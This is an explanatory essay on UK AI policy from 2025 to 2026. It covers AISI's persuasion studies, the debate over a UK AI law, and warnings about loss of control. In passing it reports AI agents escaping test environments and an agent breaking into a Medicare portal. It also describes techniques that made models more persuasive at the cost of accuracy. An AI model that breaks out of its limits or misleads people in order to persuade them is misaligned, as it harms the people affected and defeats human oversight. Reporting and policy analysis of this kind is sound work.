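*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 76,977 British adults. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that was trying to change their mind, and then rated it again. The researchers compared their answers with those of a control group who had no such conversation. The discussions lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues.

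The researchers tried eight styles of argument, including telling stories and appealing to the person's moral values. The most effective was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Using information about the person to tailor the argument, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

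Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model may run out of good facts when it has to produce a great many.

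The researchers also took a small, freely available version of Meta's Llama and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at every turn. This raised its persuasive effect from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. AISI's experiment supported the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 argument that a system well behind the frontier could still do serious harm. Agreements with the leading companies to test their newest models would not catch a danger like this one.

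The second study compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. They offered the human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, could choose the issues and had weeks to prepare. In the first three experiments, which were about political opinions, the AI systems beat every group:

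| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved a little, but not by a statistically significant amount. But when the AI had to write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

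In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, and a conversation with the AI raised it by about 21p.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The participants were also paid to read and reply for a quarter of an hour, which few people would do for a stranger with a political message. The experiments were not designed to test whether a chatbot that someone talks to every day would have more influence, or whether people would get tired of it.

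A more worrying finding is that people could hardly tell when they were being misled. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that accuracy will depend on the companies that build and run these systems, because people can't check it themselves. This is close to an argument for regulation, though they did not call for a law.

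In December 2025 AISI wrote that there was little evidence of people using AI maliciously for large-scale persuasion. Persuasion was mostly a risk that AISI expected in the future, whereas people had already lost money and jobs because of bias. Persuasion also suits a security institute, because on the day of the renaming Kyle had promised to protect Britain's "democratic values" from people who would use AI against them. A hostile state using AI to persuade people on a large scale would be a good example.

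### What remained and what dropped out

Three months after the change of name, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* listed six kinds of risk. Four were cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime and autonomous systems. The other two were social. A team on "human influence" would study persuasion, deception and emotional attachment to chatbots. A team on "societal resilience", which AISI described as new for 2025, would study what happens as AI spreads through the economy and public life.

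The second team's plans were close to what the Ada Lovelace Institute had been asking for. The team would give priority to places where people encounter AI without being able to control it or consent to it, which could include a benefits office. It would use interviews, case studies and observation, the methods of AISI's critics, as well as statistics. The risks it listed included relying too much on AI, harm to health from unreliable answers, and damage to the economy from changes in the job market. It did not list discrimination, one of the critics' main subjects, which the government ruled out that same year.

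AISI has kept publishing on social questions since then. It lists a study of how voters use chatbots to find political information (September 2025), a pilot study of whether AI makes office workers more productive (February 2026), work on chatbots that flatter their users (April 2026), and a test in five languages of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked (June 2026). Summerfield is still a research director. In June 2026 AISI was recruiting for a team called Societal Impacts, the name it had used in 2024, according to its job advertisement *Research Engineer*.

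Security has clearly taken up more of AISI's attention, however. In 2025 Adam Beaumont, a former head of AI at GCHQ, became its interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted the appointment as confirming the focus on national security. From mid-June to the end of October 2026, every post on AISI's blog was about cyberattacks, biology, the behaviour of AI agents, testing methods or partnerships. But the blog is an incomplete guide to AISI's work, because it omits the second persuasion study. AI agents also escaped from their tests during those months, including one of AISI's own, and any institute would have written about that.

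The change of name therefore narrowed AISI's social research without ending it. Research into how AI influences people's opinions and feelings changed least, continuing under the same leader with some of the same experiments. The largest effect was on bias research, in which AISI had already been gradually losing interest before the change made this official policy.

The 2025 agenda lost an earlier question about unequal treatment. In 2023 government researchers had asked whether a model gave poorer teenagers less ambitious career advice. AISI now planned to study whether people who ask AI for advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off, which could easily miss such a difference. A teenager who likes French and history may be content with the suggestion that she become a historian, unaware that the same model would have told a richer girl to become a diplomat.

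## The 2026 dispute over what a UK AI law should cover

Because bias was outside AISI's remit, anyone who wanted the state to deal with it had to look to Parliament or existing regulators. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour had promised an AI law, mainly for frontier AI. Its manifesto offered "binding regulation" for a handful of companies (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). By autumn 2026 Labour had not introduced a bill. Ministers were working on cyber defence and loss of control, while a parliamentary committee and a group of rights campaigners wanted a general law to protect people from present harms.

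### A new government without a bill

Keir Starmer's government left a general AI bill out of the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the laws it planned to pass. The speech did include bills on cybersecurity, health data, police reform and facial recognition, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026). Two months later, a minister told the House of Lords that a "regulation for growth Bill" would help Britain benefit from AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (Westminster Brief, 2026).

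Andy Burnham then replaced Starmer. On 20 July his government promoted Kanishka Narayan to minister of state for AI and gave him a place at Cabinet meetings, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

People worried about extreme risks soon put pressure on the new ministers. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. The government refused to support it but was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the ban (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

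Narayan told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He added that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Lawyers who spoke to Breese were unconvinced. John Buyers of the firm CMS thought Narayan overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who uses their work without a licence, but a developer who pays for licences may train whatever it likes. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing knew of no leading case on the question. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI in London, but dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

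Narayan's point about data centres was no stronger, because he wanted Britain to build many more. Even a complete ban on training superintelligence in Britain would not stop people there from using a model trained in California.

### Cyber defence, AI agents and loss of control

Narayan sounded more willing to legislate on 12 October, the day after The Telegraph reported that AISI could regain early access to American models. In a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out what the government would do:

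- It would use frontier AI to strengthen its own cyber defences. Two pilots had already helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems.
- AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.
- Officials would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses.
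- Ministers would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from new AI risks, including loss of control.

The extra cyber defences were the most definite of these measures, while the others were mostly promises to examine a problem. The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 Taskforce that became AISI, was leading wider work.

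Narayan argued in his speech that expert institutions such as AISI matter as much as legislation. He cited the first four factory inspectors, whom the government appointed in 1833 because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison also supports the case for a law, since the inspectors had rules to enforce and a right to enter the mills, and AISI has neither.

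Narayan also pointed to action on present harms. He said he had banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and had announced a social media ban for under-16s. Like the planned law on facial recognition, these measures each deal with a separate harm. This approach can work quickly when a harm is obvious and causes public anger. It is less likely to help someone whose application for a job or a benefit was given a low score by software, because that person may never find out.

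On 29 November AISI's directors warned Burnham that people could lose control of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day he read two passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They said nobody knew whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current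 safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof these methods would work on more powerful systems.

Burnham responded with four "guardrails", which he hoped other countries would adopt during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) explained them. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The last was that AI should be a force for good and be kept from "bad actors".

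At home, Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget had provided another £500 million to test frontier AI, fund cyber defences that use AI, and protect schools, hospitals and councils. He credited Rishi Sunak with founding AISI. The UK had therefore kept its focus on frontier AI through a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister.

The legislation Burnham promised was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties fall mainly on organisations that attackers might target, not on companies that build AI models. The week before, someone, probably using AI tools, had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The government promised only to review whether the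 bill should cover government services.

### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published its report on 14 September. Its inquiry began in July 2025 and drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten public hearings. The committee acknowledged that the government had reduced some risks, "especially around national security", but found that people in Britain had too little protection from AI already in use.

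The committee had heard about people using AI to make sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, and about software that scans faces in public without consent. It had also heard about software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. Such evidence shows that these harms happen and how, but not how common they are.

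The Joint Committee on Human Rights concentrated on the rights to equality, privacy, and an effective remedy for harm. Existing law protects all of them to some extent, but the committee called the legal position "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some part of AI, and nobody coordinates them. People often do not know that AI has affected them, and even experts may be unable to explain why a system produced a particular result.

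The committee also thought large technology companies could too easily pass legal liability to their customers. A council that buys an AI system may have neither the money nor the technical knowledge to find its faults. The committee wanted to hold responsible whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which will often be the developer.

It recommended a new regulator and an AI bill that would ban the most dangerous uses of AI, regulate others according to their risk, and impose strong sanctions on organisations that damage human rights. A new regulator could fill the gaps between existing ones, but it would need staff who understand prisons, workplaces and benefits offices as well as software. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 plan had relied more on existing regulators, which already employ some people with that knowledge.

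Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute gave evidence at the inquiry's first public hearing, on 29 October 2025. He told the committee that nobody regulated AI in recruitment or much of the public sector, that developers escaped responsibility, and that people who sought redress would probably fail. He also cited a national survey that his institute had run with the Alan Turing Institute. The committee included all three points in some form in its conclusions, but it heard many other witnesses and may well have reached them without him.

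Alex Sobel, who later proposed the ban on superintelligence, was one of the MPs who questioned Birtwistle, and he asked about discrimination, deepfakes and disability rights. His record suggests that MPs can pursue both kinds of concern, even if a government may have to choose which bill comes first.

### The joint letter and its five demands

The government had until 14 November to reply to the committee and missed the deadline. Ten people then wrote to Burnham. Their letter, dated 17 November, appeared on 1 December as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). They feared that the silence reflected a habit of overlooking human rights in AI policy. They asked for a bill that would, at a minimum:

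- place compulsory duties on everyone involved in an AI system, from development to use;
- prohibit AI technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights;
- guarantee an independent regulator with enough power and money to hold organisations to account;
- ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law;
- contain no exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights.

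Nine of the ten signatories held senior posts at campaign groups and charities: Glitch, the 5Rights Foundation, Action for Race Equality, Big Brother Watch, JUSTICE, Open Rights Group, Privacy International, the Public Law Project and the Trade Justice Movement. The tenth was Gina Neff, who runs the Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy at Cambridge.

The letter does not list the technologies to prohibit, but Open Rights Group's petition *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026) does. It calls for bans on AI that supposedly predicts crime, facial recognition that collects biometric data on a mass scale, and AI that makes decisions about asylum, immigration, welfare or policing. The last ban would be very wide. It would stop software that wrongly refuses benefits, but perhaps also software that only speeds up the approval of simple claims. A right to have a person review every refusal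 might protect claimants while still allowing those faster approvals.

Ministers would probably find the demand for no exemptions the hardest to accept, because governments usually want exceptions for police forces, immigration officials and the intelligence agencies. All three use some of the systems that worry campaigners most.

Open Rights Group, Big Brother Watch and Privacy International had also signed the 2023 open letter, which asked mainly for them to be included in the discussions. The 2026 coalition was much smaller and included no trade unions, but was far more specific about the law. Its letter does not mention loss of control or criticise AISI. Neff, who signed, had earlier received an AISI grant to study AI in the workplace, so signing did not mean rejecting AISI's work. Neither the Ada Lovelace Institute nor the Turing signed, though this does not show that they disagreed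 with the letter.

The letter and Burnham's announcement were both partly about the benefits system. The signatories were worried about software that had led to Black people being denied housing and welfare, while Burnham was worried about outsiders attacking the department that pays benefits. Both problems could cause claimants to lose money, but the cyber bill deals only with attacks.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's position

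The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a law that covered both kinds of harm. In August 2025, it set out five tests for a bill and argued that the law should regulate AI in line with aviation and medicines, according to MLex.

Birtwistle was more pessimistic about the bill two months later. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain regulated AI "only incidentally and not well", according to an uncorrected transcript of *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). The government had said the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", and he expected it to be too narrow to manage the effects of systems such as ChatGPT. He cited the removal of bias from AISI's agenda as one of several signs that ministers were deregulating.

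The Conservative MP Desmond Swayne asked Birtwistle whether it was better to regulate despite uncertainty or to wait and risk being too late. Birtwistle replied that the evidence on current risks was already "mature". He said people understood extreme risks, such as those to critical infrastructure, less well, but that some were "plausible and potentially high impact" and it was sensible to prepare for them. As in 2023, the institute argued that uncertainty about future systems should not delay rules for present ones.

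He offered several ways to legislate without writing a huge rulebook at once. Parliament could pass "no regrets" requirements that it would need however the technology developed, such as transparency from the largest companies. It could also follow the recent Automated Vehicles Act, which set up institutions first and let them write detailed standards later. Or it could give ministers a reserve power to remove dangerous products from the market.

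A framework law of this kind would partly answer the objection that tests for AI are still poor, because regulators could tighten their standards as the tests improved. But MPs would be voting for powers without knowing exactly what rules would follow.

A reserve power to withdraw products is also much weaker than the approval system the institute had proposed in 2023. In December 2025, the institute's Imogen Parker argued again that AI should be "safe before sale". A law could combine the two by requiring advance approval only for the riskiest systems, but someone would have to decide which systems those were.

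In 2026 the institute continued to work mainly on AI already in use. Its May report, *Measuring Up*, warned that public services might adopt AI faster than the government could evaluate it, and that officials had no good way to measure whether oversight was working (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). The warning is also useful to supporters of a new law, because a duty to check software for bias achieves little if nobody finds out whether the checks detect it. In June a member of the House of Lords called for a general AI bill and quoted the institute's description of the government's approach as "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

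Birtwistle commented on loss of control in response to the agent incidents of 2026. He told Breese that the cyberattacks were the latest in a series that had resulted from people developing and deploying software, whatever they intended. Only the companies that built and ran the agents could therefore be responsible, he said, because nobody else could have changed the outcome.

Birtwistle treated a runaway agent much as he would a biased recruitment program. In both cases, a company had released something harmful and should be held responsible for it. This approach makes it fairly easy to cover both in one law, but it works less well for the worst cases that AISI's directors had in mind. A company that expects to pay for damage will take more care, but liability doesn't help after an event that nobody can stop or repair. People who fear such an event therefore usually want controls before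 a model is built or run.

### The national survey

The Ada Lovelace Institute has relied heavily on public opinion in its case for a law. Its main evidence is its survey with the Turing, for which the research organisation NatCen questioned 3,513 people across the UK in November 2024. The institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey, which took place in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

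NatCen asked about specific uses of AI, in fields such as policing, healthcare and finance, because people's opinions depend on the use. According to the technology news site DIGIT, it found that 39% of the public were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. People on lower incomes saw less benefit than richer people in every use in the survey.

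These are good data on how people feel about the technologies in the survey. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains that the sample came from a probability-based panel, which is more reliable than a website where anyone can volunteer. A ten-point rise in a sample this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between ethnic groups also support the committee's view that some groups experience and fear present harms more than others.

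But the headline figure does not show what the public wants a law to cover. Someone afraid of losing her job to an algorithm and someone afraid of extinction could both say regulation would make them more comfortable. The question also did not ask people to give up anything in return, such as cheaper services or earlier access to new products. The fieldwork came well before the agent incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's worries.

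A later poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 89% supported an independent regulator for AI, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Birtwistle had told the committee that this research included trade-offs, and that people wanted AI to put fairness, safety and social benefit ahead of economic gains and the speed of innovation. This is better evidence of how people weigh growth against protection, but it does not show whether they would put present harms or extreme risks first, since "safety" could mean either, as the institute had pointed out in 2023.

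The survey also brought the Turing into the debate on legislation. In the accompanying report, the two institutes noted that the government had promised to protect people from the most significant risks of AI but had made no specific commitments on how to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*. This criticism was mild, but stronger than anything the Turing's leadership had said about government policy around the Bletchley summit.

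### Whether campaigners on extreme risks want wider protections

Some groups that campaign on extreme risks now mention human rights, but their main demands are still about advanced AI. On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, three of them, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, published a statement. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) warned that AI could escape human control, but that this was "not the only risk it poses", and also named large-scale manipulation, including of children, and systematic violations of human rights. Its main demand, however, was a limit on recursive self-improvement.

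The Future of Life Institute, which had attended the Bletchley summit, made the same demand four days later. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026) responded to a joint statement by heads of state on frontier AI. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the campaign group ControlAI was working with legislators in other countries on superintelligence bans similar to Sobel's.

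These groups do not necessarily oppose wider protections. A campaign with one demand is easier to explain, and its supporters may believe that everything else depends on winning it. But there is little sign that the groups would spend much effort on a bill about facial recognition or benefits. In 2023, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which signed the communique at Bletchley alongside the Ada Lovelace Institute, went further by asking for laws on harms that AI was already causing.

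The most developed attempt to bring the two agendas together came from MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, who had heard from Wendy Hall and Neil Lawrence in April. The committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Most were about frontier AI. For instance, AISI had no statutory powers to see models, and nobody could order a company to halt a release or report an incident. The committee valued AISI's voluntary relationships with companies but pointed out that they guaranteed none of these things. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made much the same argument in 2024.

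The MPs also listed the lack of redress as a gap, and wanted a framework of digital rights that would give people protections and remedies. They thought no single approach would be enough, and suggested combining targeted rules and digital rights with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Separate bills could then cover frontier AI and present harms, but ministers would have to explain how all the laws worked together.

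AISI would have to adapt to any of this. Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that it was already treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

### What each kind of law would require

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal for Medicare data, and the Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor. A comparable British case would be an agent breaking into a health service portal.

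The human rights committee's evidence on prisons suggests a hypothetical case of discrimination. A program gives a Black prisoner a higher risk score than a white prisoner with a similar record, and staff use the score to decide how strictly to hold him. Neither bill exists, so the requirements below are inferences from the two committees' proposals.

| | Frontier-only law | General law based on rights |
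|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into a health portal | The developer must show beforehand that it can contain the agent, give testers access, and report the breach quickly. A public body can order it to stop the agent. | The developer is liable if it was best placed to prevent the breach. Patients can seek redress for the loss of their privacy. |
| Program scores prisoners unfairly | Nothing, unless the program is built on a frontier model. | The prison service and its supplier must check scores for unequal treatment, tell the prisoner about the program and let him challenge the result. A regulator can ban or restrict it. |

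A frontier-only law would be better at preventing the breach. Agents have escaped from test environments, so one could do damage before its developer had sold it to anybody. A law that applied only to the use of AI products might come too late. A general law could include duties on developers during testing, but its drafters would have to add them. They have a reason to do so, because the human rights committee wants to hold developers responsible.

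A law covering only frontier AI would do almost nothing for the prisoner. The software that scores him may be a simple statistical program, far behind the frontier. British law already prohibits racial discrimination, but he has to know about the program before he can complain, and then somebody has to compare his score with other people's. If the prison later replaced the program with one built on a frontier model, pre-release tests for cyberattacks or loss of control would not reveal that it was treating him unfairly.

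The two laws would also impose different burdens. Frontier rules might apply to about a dozen companies, most of them foreign, and Britain could enforce them mainly through those companies' business in the country. A general law would cover thousands of employers, councils and suppliers, which is a reason to expect it to take longer and meet more opposition, though a framework law like the one Birtwistle suggested could introduce the duties gradually.

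The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not help the prisoner and would only partly address the breach. It would require the health service to report a serious attack within 24 hours but, as Burnham's office described it, would not require the same of the company whose agent broke in.
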